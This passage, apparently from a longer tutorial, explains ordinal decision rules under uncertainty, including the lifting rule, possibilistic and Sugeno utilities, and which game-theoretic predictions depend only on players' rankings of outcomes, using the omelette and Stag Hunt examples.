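We can also ignore states in which the acts tie. If f′ and g′ both give y in those states instead of x, the axiom still applies, and we then compare the event that f does better with the event that g does better.

Fargier and Perny call this the *lifting rule*, after the 1997 proposal by Dubois and colleagues. They prove that no other rule satisfies the axiom if the chooser can rank all sure outcomes, ranks them the same way in every state that matters, and considers every act at least as good as itself.

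A cook who thinks the egg is more likely to be fresh than rotten ranks breaking it into the omelette first, breaking it into the cup second and throwing it away last. If the cook thinks it is more likely to be rotten, the order reverses. The cup comes first only if the cook finds the two states equally likely, and then all three acts tie. Dubois and colleagues expect that a cook who follows this rule would often go hungry and would throw away many fresh eggs.

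### Three acts that beat each other in a circle

If likelihoods are probabilities, the lifting rule can also produce preferences that form a cycle. Dubois and colleagues give an example with six states.

| State | Probability | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/9 | 5 | 0 | −25 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 100 | −15 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 0 | 100 | −40 |
| 4 | 2/9 | 0 | −10 | 20 |
| 5 | 1/9 | −10 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 2/9 | −10 | 10 | 0 |

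Act f does better than g in states 1, 2 and 4, which have a total probability of 5/9. Act g does better than h in states 1, 3 and 6, and h does better than f in states 4, 5 and 6, also with a total probability of 5/9 in each case. The chooser therefore prefers f to g, g to h and h to f. Someone could charge a chooser who holds g a small fee to swap it for f, another to swap f for h, and a third to swap h for g. The chooser would then hold g again, having paid three fees.

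Only the order of the numbers in each row matters. If they were utilities, their averages would be about 8.9 for f, 9.4 for g and −1.1 for h. An expected utility maximiser would then put h last, but the lifting rule ranks h above f.

The cycle is easier to understand if we think of the states as voters and the acts as candidates. Each of the six possible orders of f, g and h occurs in exactly one state. The three states with probability 2/9 have the orders f-g-h, h-f-g and g-h-f. In two of these three states f beats g, in two g beats h, and in two h beats f. The other three states have the opposite orders but half the probability, so they don't cancel the cycle.

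The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such cycles in majority voting in the eighteenth century. Fargier and Perny adapt his example to three equally likely states. Act f gives the best, middle and worst outcomes in the three states, g gives the middle, worst and best, and h gives the worst, best and middle. Again f beats g, g beats h and h beats f, now each with probability 2/3. But all three acts give the same lottery, so someone who cares only about outcomes and their probabilities should be indifferent between them.

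The rule can even favour a stochastically dominated act. Suppose f gives 6, 4 and 2 in three equally likely states, and g gives 5, 3 and 7. The rule favours f because it does better in two of the three states. But g stochastically dominates f, since its worst, middle and best outcomes (3, 5 and 7) are each better than f's (2, 4 and 6).

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting suggests that the trouble goes beyond majority rule. Suppose there are at least three candidates, and a voting rule turns any set of individual rankings into a complete, transitive group ranking. Suppose also that the rule meets two conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, and it ranks any two candidates using only the voters' rankings of those two. Then one voter is a dictator. State-by-state ordinal invariance is the counterpart of the second condition, with the added requirement that the names of the acts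 don't matter.

### Votes over quantiles and non-transitive dice

Han's vote over quantiles treats the fractions between 0 and 1 as voters. Unlike the lifting rule, it depends only on the lotteries, and it respects dominance. But it produces cycles, as we saw with the lotteries A (3, 4 or 8), B (2, 6 or 7) and C (1, 5 or 9).

We get another cycle if we treat the lotteries as three independent dice. A roll of A and a roll of B can combine in nine equally likely ways, and A is higher in five of them. B is also higher than C in five of nine, and C is higher than A in five of nine. Dice like these are called non-transitive. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2008) note in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty* that some researchers have proposed comparing gambles by the probability that each outperforms the other, and they cite experimental evidence that supports this as a description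 of how people choose.

Order-preserving transformations on a common scale never change which die is higher or which quantile is better. Both methods of voting are therefore ordinally invariant in the weaker sense, but neither gives a transitive ranking.

### What transitivity requires of likelihood

Suppose we keep state-by-state invariance and also require strict preference to be transitive, so that anyone who prefers f to g and g to h also prefers f to h. If at least three outcomes rank at different levels, these two conditions together greatly restrict which judgments of likelihood the chooser can make.

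Dubois and colleagues' proof uses three acts. In a simple version, A, B and C are events of which no two can happen together.

| | A | B | C | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | best | middle | middle | middle |
| g | middle | best | middle | middle |
| h | worst | best | best | middle |

1. Suppose the chooser thinks A is likelier than B. Since f does better than g if A happens and worse if B happens, the chooser prefers f to g.
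2. Suppose the chooser also thinks A is likelier than C. Since g does better than h if A happens and worse if C happens, the chooser prefers g to h.
3. By transitivity, the chooser prefers f to h. But f does better than h only if A happens, and worse if either B or C happens. The chooser must therefore think A is likelier than "B or C".

We can repeat the argument with more events, so an event is likelier than any union of events that are each less likely than it and can't occur together with it. Probabilities don't generally work this way. If an egg has a 0.4 chance of being fresh, a 0.3 chance of being stale and a 0.3 chance of being rotten, then "fresh" is likelier than either "stale" or "rotten" alone, but less likely than "stale or rotten".

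*Possibility theory* does work this way. It gives each state a plausibility on an ordered scale, and an event is as plausible as its most plausible state. Adding less plausible states to an event therefore doesn't change the event's plausibility. In 2003, Dubois and colleagues showed that, under additional conditions, the chooser's judgments must come from a single plausibility scale of this kind, which is unique up to order-preserving transformations. Without such conditions, the judgments can be less complete.

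Preferences can avoid cycles if probabilities fall steeply enough from the most likely state to the least likely. Fargier and Perny give the three states of their Condorcet example probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The chooser then prefers f to g, g to h and f to h, but only because the first state is more probable than the other two together.

### Reckless or undecided

Fargier and Perny proved that, for such a chooser, there is exactly one set of states, which we can call the *core*, with two properties. If f does better than g throughout the core, the chooser prefers f, whatever happens in the other states. If g does better than f in even one core state, the chooser doesn't strictly prefer f. Voting theorists call this arrangement an oligarchy, because a group of voters can impose any preference they all share and each of them has a veto.

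If the core contains only one state, the chooser is reckless. A cook who finds "fresh" more plausible than "rotten" breaks the egg into the omelette, even if a rotten egg would cause fatal food poisoning. The less plausible state matters only when two acts tie in the more plausible one.

If the core contains every state, the chooser strictly prefers one act to another only if it does at least as well in every state and better in some, so they have no preference when a choice involves a trade-off between states. If the core contains several states but not all, the chooser ignores disasters outside the core and still has no preference when each act does better than the other in some state inside it.

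Their indifference need not be transitive. Suppose the cook finds the two states equally plausible and could break the egg into the omelette in a way that leaves a cup to wash if the egg is fresh but still ruins the meal if it is rotten. This is worse than breaking it into the omelette without using a cup. But each of these acts ties with throwing the egg away, because each does better if the egg is fresh and worse if it is rotten. Fargier and Perny show that to make indifference transitive too, the cook must rank all the states that matter by plausibility, with no ties. The cook then always prefers the act that does better in the most plausible state in which the two acts differ.

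Fargier and Perny considered weakening their assumptions. Letting the ranking of outcomes vary from state to state doesn't help, because the problem is still how to combine rankings. Replacing full transitivity with the weaker requirement that there be no cycles doesn't help much either, because some state still has a veto.

They suggest dropping the part of the axiom that forbids comparisons with a third act. The chooser could set a target for each state and rank acts by the likelihood of reaching it. Suppose the cook is satisfied with a six-egg omelette and a cup to wash if the egg is fresh, and with a five-egg omelette and a cup to wash if it is rotten. If the chance of a fresh egg is 0.7, using the cup reaches the target with probability 1, breaking the egg into the omelette with probability 0.7, and throwing it away with probability 0.3. The ranking is transitive because each act has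 a single score. Rescaling each state's outcomes separately doesn't change the ranking, provided the targets are rescaled with them. This is Manski's threshold rule with a different threshold in each state, and the cook still has to choose the thresholds.

### How the rule differs from expected utility

Bouyssou and Pirlot built a general model that includes both expected utility and the lifting rule, which they call "likely dominance". In the model, a function p(x, y) measures how much better outcome x is than outcome y, with p(y, x) = −p(x, y). The chooser works out this difference in each state and combines the results with a function F, which never falls when one of the differences rises:

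f ≿ g exactly when F(p(f(s₁), g(s₁)), …, p(f(sₙ), g(sₙ))) ≥ 0

For expected utility, p(x, y) is the difference in utility, u(x) − u(y), and F is the probability-weighted sum. For a lifting rule with probabilities, F is the same, but p(x, y) is 1 if x is better than y, −1 if x is worse, and 0 if the two are equally good.

In the choice between breaking the egg into the omelette and using the cup, the egg has a 0.7 chance of being fresh. With the ranks from 1 to 6 as utilities, the omelette is ahead by 1 if the egg is fresh and behind by 2 if it is rotten, so its overall lead is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. Lowering the utility of having nothing to eat from 1 to 0 changes the lead to 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which is why it reversed the choice earlier. Under the lifting rule, the omelette's lead is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in both cases.

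Bouyssou and Pirlot characterise the rule with four conditions, besides the requirement that every act is at least as good as itself. Expected utility satisfies two of them:

- The chooser can compare the sizes of any two differences between outcomes, and the comparison comes out the same way in every state.
- If the difference between x and y is at least as large as the difference between z and w, then the difference between w and z is at least as large as the difference between y and x.

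The remaining two conditions together allow at most three sizes of difference, which correspond to better, equal and worse. No improvement can therefore count as larger than another. Expected utility generally violates this, because it can treat losing a whole meal as worse than washing a cup.

None of the four conditions includes transitivity. On this account, the rule produces cycles because it ignores the sizes of differences. Neither rule can explain the choices in Allais's example, because both satisfy Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which requires the chooser to ignore states in which two acts give the same outcome.

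### Putting likelihood and value on one scale

Another way to avoid both cycles and recklessness is to use a single ordered scale for the plausibility of states and the value of outcomes. This gives up state-by-state invariance, because outcomes in different states share a scale, but it doesn't require averages. *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory* (Dubois and Prade, 1995) uses only three operations, which are taking the higher of two levels, taking the lower, and reversing the scale.

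If π(s) is the plausibility of state s and n is the function that reverses the scale, the *pessimistic utility* of an act f is

U⁻(f) = min over all states s of max(n(π(s)), u(f(s)))

This is maximin with an allowance for implausible states. If a state is fully plausible, n(π(s)) is the bottom of the scale and the outcome there counts in full. If it is less plausible, n(π(s)) is a floor, and a bad outcome counts as being no worse than the floor. The *optimistic utility* is the corresponding modification of maximax:

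U⁺(f) = max over all states s of min(π(s), u(f(s)))

For the cook, we can use a scale from 1 to 6 for both outcomes and plausibility, so n(t) = 7 − t. At least one state must have a plausibility of 6. If "fresh" has 6 and "rotten" has 5, the floor in the rotten state is 2. Breaking the egg into the omelette is then worth 2, the lower of 6 and 2, and using the cup is worth 3, the lower of 5 and 3.

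| Plausibility of fresh, rotten | Omelette | Cup | Throw away | Pessimist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 | omelette |
| 6, 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | omelette or cup |
| 6, 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | cup |
| 6, 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 | cup |
| 3, 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | throw away |

When seriously in doubt, the pessimist uses the cup, an act the lifting rule never clearly recommends. The optimist breaks the egg into the omelette whenever "fresh" is fully plausible.

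These recommendations depend on how the two rankings are placed on a common scale. Fargier and Perny show this with two states, one with a plausibility of 1 and the other with a plausibility of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Act f gives the best of four outcomes in the more plausible state and the worst in the other, while g gives the second best and the third best. If the outcomes have utilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, f is worth 0.4 and g is worth 0.3. If the utilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, f is worth 0.6 and g is worth 0.7. The outcomes are ranked the same way in both cases. In the first case, though, all the utilities are below the floor of 0.5, so the less plausible state has no effect, while in the second they are all above it.

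The chooser therefore has to compare degrees of plausibility with outcomes. One way is to ask which sure outcome is as good as a bet that gives the best outcome if an event happens and the worst if it doesn't. But for the cook, breaking the egg into the omelette is such a bet on freshness. To place "fresh" on the scale, the cook must judge how good that act is, which is a large part of the original decision.

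### The Sugeno integral

Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (1998), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, treat both utilities as special cases of a more general rule. Let σ(A) be the chooser's confidence in an event A, measured on the same scale as outcomes. The only requirements are that σ runs from the bottom of the scale for an impossible event to the top for a certain one, and never falls when we add states to an event. The *Sugeno integral* of an act f is

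U(f) = max over all levels λ of min(λ, σ(f reaches λ or better))

If an act has only two possible outcomes, this is the median of three levels: the worse outcome, the better outcome and the chooser's confidence of getting the better one. Dubois and colleagues use the example of a lottery whose prize changes from a trip to the seaside to a less attractive trip to the mountains. Suppose the seaside is at level 6, the mountains are at 4, and winning nothing is at 1. A person whose confidence of winning is at level 3 values the lottery at 3 with either prize, so they are indifferent to the change. If their confidence is at level 5, the lottery's value falls from 5 to 4, and they consider it as good as a sure trip to the mountains. An expected utility maximiser with some chance of winning and some of losing would find the new lottery worse than both the old one and a sure trip to the mountains.

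The rule also differs from expected utility when we limit an act's best outcomes. Suppose an act g and a sure outcome y are both better than an act f. Under the Sugeno integral, g remains better than f even if we lower every outcome of g that is better than y to y. In Dubois and colleagues' counterexample for expected utility, g gives 1,000 with probability 0.93 and 2 otherwise, while f gives 3 with probability 0.93 and 100 otherwise. The average of f is 9.79, so both g and a sure 10 are better. But if we lower g's 1,000 to 10, its average falls to 9.44, which is below f's.

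Quantile rules don't need a shared scale for outcomes and likelihood, because they use the same likelihood cut-off at every level of outcome. The Sugeno integral uses a higher cut-off for higher levels of outcome, so rescaling the outcomes alone can change the choice.

### Coarse ties and the return to expected utility

When "fresh" has a plausibility of 6 and "rotten" has 3, the pessimistic cook is indifferent between the omelette and the cup. The cook is also indifferent between breaking the egg directly into the omelette and doing so in a way that leaves a cup to wash if the egg is fresh. The second method is worse if the egg is fresh and no better if it is rotten, but the floor of 4 gives both methods the same value.

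Weng (2005), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, explains why such ties are common. Weng considers a rule that combines the optimistic and pessimistic utilities and has 2k − 1 possible values on a scale with k levels. With five outcomes and 11 levels, Weng's formula gives 61,051 different lotteries but only 21 values. In one of Weng's examples, the chooser is indifferent between getting the second-best outcome for sure and a lottery in which the best and second-best outcomes are equally plausible, although the lottery can't turn out worse.

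Fargier and Sabbadin (2005), in *Qualitative decision under uncertainty*, asked whether a qualitative rule could avoid these ties and always prefer one act to another if it does at least as well in every state and better in some. They replaced the minimum and maximum with finer comparisons called *leximin* and *leximax*. Leximin compares the worst levels first, then the second worst if those are equal, and so on, while leximax starts from the best. The refined rules are special cases of expected utility.

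If a pessimist finds the two states of the egg equally plausible, for example, we can give each state a probability of one half and the outcome with rank t a utility of −3^(6−t). From best to worst, the utilities are then −1, −3, −9, −27, −81 and −243.

| Act | Ranks if fresh, rotten | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Use the cup | 5, 3 | −15 |
| Throw the egg away | 2, 4 | −45 |
| Break it into the omelette | 6, 1 | −122 |
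| Break it into the omelette, with a cup to wash if fresh | 5, 1 | −123 |

This is the same order as leximin gives, and it breaks the tie between the last two acts. Each step down the ranking is three times as bad as the step above it, so improving the outcome in the worse state always outweighs a loss in the better state, provided the better state's outcome stays above the improved one. Any factor above 2 would give the same order, and with more states, a factor greater than the number of states is enough. If the states differ in plausibility, their probabilities must also fall steeply from one level of plausibility to the next.

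Fargier and Sabbadin point out that the chooser can still make these decisions using only minimum, maximum and reversal. The numbers come from the ranking, so relabelling the outcomes without changing their order doesn't change the utilities. But this makes the chooser an unusually cautious expected utility maximiser. The cook would rather have the outcome with rank 3 in both states (expected utility −27) than rank 6 in one and rank 2 in the other (expected utility −41). A less cautious cook might choose the second option, but would have to say how much better one outcome is than another.

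## Which predictions of game theory depend only on how players rank outcomes?

In the examples so far, the outcome depended on the chooser's act and on a state such as the weather or the freshness of an egg. In a game, the state includes the choices of other people, who are trying to anticipate what the chooser will do. Game theorists describe a game with simultaneous moves by listing the players, each player's actions, and each player's payoff from every combination of actions. They usually take the payoffs to be von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, so that players rank lotteries by their expected payoff.

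Expected utility maximisation assumes more in a game than in an individual decision, as Bonanno (2012) points out in *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*. Theorists normally assume that the players know which game they are playing, so each player must know how the others rank every lottery, which depends partly on how cautious they are. Some predictions require players to know only how the others rank the outcomes, which is a much weaker assumption.

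### Pure-strategy equilibria

An action is a *best response* to the other players' actions if no other action would give the player a higher payoff against them. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. The equilibrium is *pure* if each player chooses a single action, and *mixed* if at least one player uses a mixed strategy, a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities.

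In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag (Up and Left) or settle for hares (Down and Right). Hillas and Kohlberg (2002), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, give it these payoffs, with Row's first and Column's second:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| Down | 7, 0 | 8, 8 |

Up and Left form a pure equilibrium because each player prefers 9 to 7. Down and Right form another because each player prefers 8 to the alternative. These comparisons depend only on rankings, so both pairs remain equilibria under any order-preserving transformation of either player's payoffs. Row also compares only outcomes in the same column of the table, so we could apply a different increasing function to Row's payoffs in each column without changing the equilibria. If we treat Column's actions as states, pure equilibria have state-by-state ordinal invariance.

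The hunters can't tell from the rankings which of the two equilibria to expect. Row should play Up only if the probability that Column plays Left is at least 0.8, and this threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

Some games have no pure equilibrium. In a finite game, we can look for one by starting anywhere and letting one player at a time switch to a best response whenever that is an improvement. The process either stops at a pure equilibrium or enters a cycle. *Ordinal Games* studies such cycles for players who have rankings but no utilities. When two players have two actions each, games without a pure equilibrium are fairly uncommon. *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games* cites a 1976 list of the 78 strategically different games in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. By our count, 72 of the 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings produce a cycle. These 72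 fall into groups of eight that differ only in the labels of the players and actions, so nine of the 78 games have no pure equilibrium.

### Deleting dominated actions

One action *strictly dominates* another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. It *weakly dominates* the other if it never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. When the dominating strategy is a single action, both relations depend only on rankings. Bonanno shows how far they can take us with the following game. The table numbers each player's outcomes upwards from 1 for the worst, which changes some of Bonanno's payoffs but not their order:

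| | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 2 | 3, 1 |
| B | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 1, 3 | 5, 2 |
| C | 5, 1 | 3, 3 | 6, 2 | 4, 1 |
| D | 2, 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 | 6, 2 |

1. For Column, g is better than h in every row, so we delete h.
2. Without h, C is better than D for Row in every column, so we delete D.
3. Without D, f is better than g for Column, so we delete g.
4. Without g, A is better than C for Row, so we delete C.

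Only A, B, e and f remain, and none of them dominates another. Bonanno proves that this procedure finds exactly the combinations that can occur when the players are rational, believe that they all are, believe that they all believe it, and so on. Rationality here requires only that no other action would do better than the player's own against every combination the player considers possible, so the player doesn't need to assign probabilities to them.

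One direction of the proof follows the order of the deletions. A rational Column never plays h, a rational Row who believes this never plays D, and so on. For the other direction, suppose each player considers all of the other's surviving actions possible. No surviving action dominates another, so all of them are rational.

The rankings narrow the 16 combinations to four, but they don't determine which of the four will be played. If Row plays A, Column prefers f. Row then prefers B, Column responds with e, and Row goes back to A.

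### Mixed equilibria

A simpler game has the same kind of cycle:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

Its only equilibrium is mixed. Suppose Column plays Left with probability q. If Up gave Row a higher average than Down, Row would always play Up and Column would switch to Right. If Down gave a higher average, Row would always play Down and Column would switch to Left. In equilibrium, Row must therefore be indifferent:

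3q = q + 2(1 − q), so q = 1/2

Squaring Row's payoffs turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1, 4 and 9, which keeps them in the same order. But the condition becomes

9q = q + 4(1 − q), so q = 1/3

Column now plays Left a third of the time instead of half the time, although we changed only Row's payoffs. Row still plays Up half the time, because Row's probabilities have to make Column indifferent and Column's payoffs haven't changed. So the prediction about Column depends on Row's attitude to risk, which Column would have to know.

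Raising Row's payoffs to other powers has these effects:

| Power | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Left | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Low powers make Row more risk-averse. Because Up could yield 0, Row is then willing to play it only if Column nearly always plays Left. A suitable transformation can make the equilibrium probability of Left any value strictly between 0 and 1. The rankings imply that there is a single equilibrium, in which both players randomise, but they don't restrict Column's probabilities any further.

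### Which transformations preserve every equilibrium?

Multiplying all of Row's payoffs by a positive number leaves the equilibria of any game unchanged. So does adding a constant, which may differ from column to column. For example, adding 10 to Row's payoffs whenever Column plays Left raises the payoffs from Up and Down equally, so q is still 1/2. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) calls these changes positive affine transformations and proves that no others preserve the equilibria of every game.

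We can see why by applying one increasing function φ to all of Row's payoffs. Suppose Up gives Row x against Left and y against Right, while Down gives z in both cases, where z = λx + (1 − λ)y for some λ between 0 and 1. Row is indifferent when Column plays Left with probability λ. For this to remain true after the transformation, we need

φ(z) = λφ(x) + (1 − λ)φ(y)

If this holds for all x, y and λ, then φ must multiply its input by a constant and add another constant, as in the earlier proof about lotteries. If Column gets the same payoff from every outcome, Column is willing to play any mixed strategy, and any such strategy forms an equilibrium with each of Row's best responses to it. Any change in Row's best responses therefore changes the set of equilibria.

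Tewolde's theorem is more general because it allows each player a different function for every cell of the table, and the functions need not be increasing or even continuous. But each new payoff must depend only on the same player's old payoff in the same cell. Tewolde and Conitzer (2024), in a later paper also titled *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, note that other transformations may work if we drop this restriction or consider only some games.

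In some games, the equilibrium depends only on how players rank outcomes. For example, if each player has an action that strictly dominates all the others, any order-preserving transformation of the payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, characterise when two given games have the same best responses.

### A bet on two teams

Dominance also becomes cardinal once we allow mixed strategies to dominate. Gafarov and Salcedo (2014), in *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion*, use the example of a bet on the World Cup final between Argentina and Germany:

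| | Argentina wins | Germany wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Argentina | 2 | 0 |
| Bet on Germany | 0 | 2 |
| Do not bet | g | g |

The ranking of outcomes is the same for any g between 0 and 2, and neither bet dominates not betting. But tossing a fair coin to decide which team to back gives an average payoff of 1 whichever team wins. This mixed strategy strictly dominates not betting if g is below 1. No other mixture has a higher average payoff in its worse case, so if g is 1 or more, no mixture strictly dominates not betting.

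By a lemma that goes back to Abraham Wald and David Pearce, an action is a best response to some belief about the other players exactly when no mixed strategy strictly dominates it. With more than two players, beliefs may treat the others' choices as correlated. If g is below 1, betting on the likelier team is always better than not betting, because it gives at least 1 on average. If g is at least 1, not betting is a best response to the belief that the teams are equally likely to win.

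An action is *rationalisable* if it survives when we repeatedly delete actions that are not best responses to any belief about the other players' remaining actions. Unlike Nash equilibrium, rationalisability doesn't assume that players' beliefs about one another are correct. But it depends on their attitudes to risk, because they maximise expected utility using the probabilities they assign to the others' actions.

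### When players know only each other's rankings

*Pure Strategy Dominance* (Börgers, 1993) assumes that players maximise expected utility but that only their rankings of outcomes are common knowledge. If no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, the actions that remain possible are those left after repeatedly deleting any action dominated by another single action. Gafarov and Salcedo list the paper among several with similar results.

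A dominated action can never be a best response, whatever the utilities, so we only need to show that every other action is a best response for some utilities that fit the ranking. Suppose no single action dominates Row's action a, and Column has n actions, with n at least 2.

1. Give the outcomes negative utilities, so that each step down Row's ranking is n times as bad as the step above: −1, −n, −n², and so on.
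2. Choose Row's belief so that the worse a's outcome is in a column, the less likely that column is. We can do this in exact inverse proportion, so that a loses the same expected amount, c, in every column. Its total expected loss is nc.
3. Take any other action b. Since b does not dominate a, there is a column in which b's outcome is worse. In that column alone, b's expected loss is at least nc. It also loses something in every other column, so its total is greater than nc.

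Row's best response to this belief is therefore a. The same utilities work for all of Row's actions and after every round of deletion, so with these utilities the rationalisable actions are exactly those that survive repeated deletion of actions dominated by another single action.

These utilities can imply an extremely cautious player. If Column has ten actions, each step down the ranking must be ten times as bad as the one before. Gafarov and Salcedo prove that a factor equal to the smaller of the two players' action counts is enough, but even this factor grows without limit as games get larger. A prediction based only on rankings may therefore include actions that only an implausibly cautious player would choose.

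### Why caution makes more actions possible

Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, keeps the players' preferences over combinations of actions fixed and varies their preferences over lotteries. He proves that the set of rationalisable actions never shrinks when players become more risk-averse. Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, prove the result independently and also allow for infinitely many actions.

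They acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive, since caution should make risky actions less attractive. In their example, which is like the bet above, a correct bet pays 1, an incorrect bet pays nothing, and not betting pays 1/3. A risk-neutral person always bets. If a person's utility is instead the square root of the payment, not betting is worth about 0.58 to them, so they decline to bet when each team's chance of winning is between 0.42 and 0.58. They will still bet on either team if they are confident enough that it will win, so caution has added an action they might choose without removing any.

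The rationalisable set also has an upper bound, reached when players are extremely risk averse, and a lower bound, reached when they are extremely risk loving. Weinstein describes each bound with a procedure for eliminating actions. When there are no ties, by the argument about steep utilities, the upper bound is the set of actions that survive when only actions dominated by another single action are deleted.

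For the lower bound, suppose each step up the ranking multiplies Row's utility by more than the number of Row's actions. If every column has some action that beats *a*, even if that action differs between columns, then choosing at random among all of Row's actions strictly dominates *a*. An action therefore survives only if it is a best response to at least one particular combination of the others' surviving actions. In the World Cup example, not betting is within the upper bound but outside the lower one.

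The rationalisable set depends only on rankings if the two bounds coincide, as they do in Bonanno's game. Repeated deletion leaves at most A, B, e and f. A is a best response to e, e to B, B to f, and f to A, so all four are rationalisable whatever the players' attitudes to risk.

Weinstein also proves that, apart from exceptional cases such as games with ties, all Nash equilibria of two-player games are close to pure when the players are extremely risk-averse or extremely risk-loving. In the earlier table, Column's strategy moves towards a pure one at both ends, where the chance of Left is 0.90 and 0.02.

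Extremely risk-averse players still differ from players who follow maximin. Battigalli and colleagues show this with an example about aversion to unknown probabilities, and the same calculation applies to risk. Suppose we add to their example a hedged bet that pays 2/7 if Argentina wins and 6/7 if Germany wins. It pays 4/7 on average when the teams are equally likely to win, so it is a best response for a risk-neutral player. By the theorem, it is also a best response to some belief at every higher level of risk aversion. But a maximin player never chooses it. If they think either team could win, not betting has a better worst case (1/3 against 2/7), and if they are sure of the winner, they bet on that team.

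### The exact conditions for dominance

Weinstein's theorem concerns concave and convex transformations. Curello and colleagues ask which transformations, of any shape, enlarge or shrink the *undominated set*, the actions that no mixed strategy dominates, in every finite problem. "Enlarge" and "shrink" include leaving the set as it was. They even allow an action's new payoff in one column to depend on its old payoffs in the others. Their answer, for both strict and weak dominance, is as follows:

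- A transformation always shrinks the undominated set if and only if it applies a strictly increasing, convex function to each column separately.
- Apart from degenerate cases in which some functions are constant, a transformation always enlarges the set if and only if it applies an increasing, concave function to each column separately. (For weak dominance, the functions must be strictly increasing.)

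The functions may differ from column to column. By Pratt's theorem, the conditions mean that the player becomes less (or more) risk-averse against each combination of the others' actions.

If g is exactly 1, not betting just avoids strict dominance. Any transformation that moves the utility of 1 below the average of the utilities of 0 and 2 makes the coin toss dominate not betting. Cubing does this, because it turns 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 8. A transformation that never removes actions must therefore be concave. Cubing can also add actions when payoffs are negative. Suppose the bets pay 0 or −2 and not betting pays −1.2. The coin toss averages −1, so it dominates not betting. After cubing, the coin toss averages −4 and not betting gives about −1.7, so the coin toss no longer dominates it.

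Only a straight line is both concave and convex, so a transformation that never changes the undominated set must multiply the payoffs in each column by a positive number and add a constant. The multiplier can vary between columns, whereas Tewolde's theorem requires the same multiplier for every column. In the game with the mixed equilibrium, doubling Row's payoffs in the Left column leaves both of Row's actions undominated but lowers the equilibrium probability of Left from 1/2 to 1/3.

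Curello and colleagues' results imply that if only single actions can dominate, applying any strictly increasing function to the payoffs in each column leaves the set of undominated actions unchanged.

### What Mertens means by "ordinality"

Some game theorists use "ordinal" in a different sense, which comes from Jean-François Mertens. In *Ordinality in non cooperative games* (2004), he derives a simple test from a definition he calls "highly abstract and apparently unmanageable". In Hillas and Kohlberg's explanation, two games are ordinally equivalent if every player has the same best responses in both, whatever they believe about the others. A solution is ordinal if it is the same for equivalent games.

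To obtain an equivalent version of the Stag Hunt, they subtract 7 from Row's payoffs when Column plays Left, and 7 from Column's payoffs when Row plays Up:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

Row's best response is still Up when the chance of Left is above 0.8 and Down when it is below, but Row's ranking of the outcomes has changed. Row liked (Up, Left) best in the original game (9 against 8) and now likes (Down, Right) best (8 against 2). Ordinal equivalence in Mertens's sense therefore doesn't require players to rank outcomes the same way in both games.

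Games in which players rank outcomes the same way aren't necessarily equivalent either. In the game with the mixed equilibrium, suppose the chance of Left is 0.4. Row's best response is Down with the original payoffs (an expected payoff of 1.6, against 1.2 for Up) but Up with the squared ones (3.6, against 2.8 for Down). Nash equilibrium, including mixed equilibria, is ordinal in Mertens's sense because it depends only on best responses. But mixed equilibria can change when payoffs are transformed in a way that preserves their order.

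Hillas and Kohlberg make a claim only about which behaviour is self-enforcing, meaning that nobody has an incentive to depart from it. They don't claim that people will choose the same equilibrium in both versions of the Stag Hunt. The same choice in both would be surprising, since the players do best by hunting the stag in one version and hares in the other.

The test reported from Mertens's work also uses beliefs that give every action of the other players some chance, so it excludes strategies that are optimal only if the player rules out some of those actions. Relabelling actions, or adding one that duplicates an existing mixed strategy, does not change the test's result.

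In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, Govindan and Wilson (2025) apply related requirements to the choice among equilibria. They require a solution to stay the same when we add strategically irrelevant actions or players, because they hold that rational players shouldn't be subject to framing effects. They describe this as preserving each player's "preference ranking over his actions". A player forms that ranking by averaging cardinal payoffs, so it can change even when his ranking of outcomes does not.

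## Can players mix strategies or divide gains without numerical payoffs?

A player facing an opponent who randomises normally finds the best response by averaging payoffs, and a ranking of outcomes often doesn't determine which average is highest. Pieroth and Bichler (2022), in *α-Rank-Collections*, use the Hawk-Dove game to show that the problem can arise even when nobody randomises. Two players can each fight for a prize or retreat. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize or getting hurt. Both players prefer winning the prize to getting nothing, and getting nothing to getting hurt. If these outcomes have utilities of 4, 0 and −2, fighting a fighter is worth 1 on average, which is better than the 0 from retreating, but if the utilities are 2, 0 and −4, fighting is worth −1 and retreating is better.

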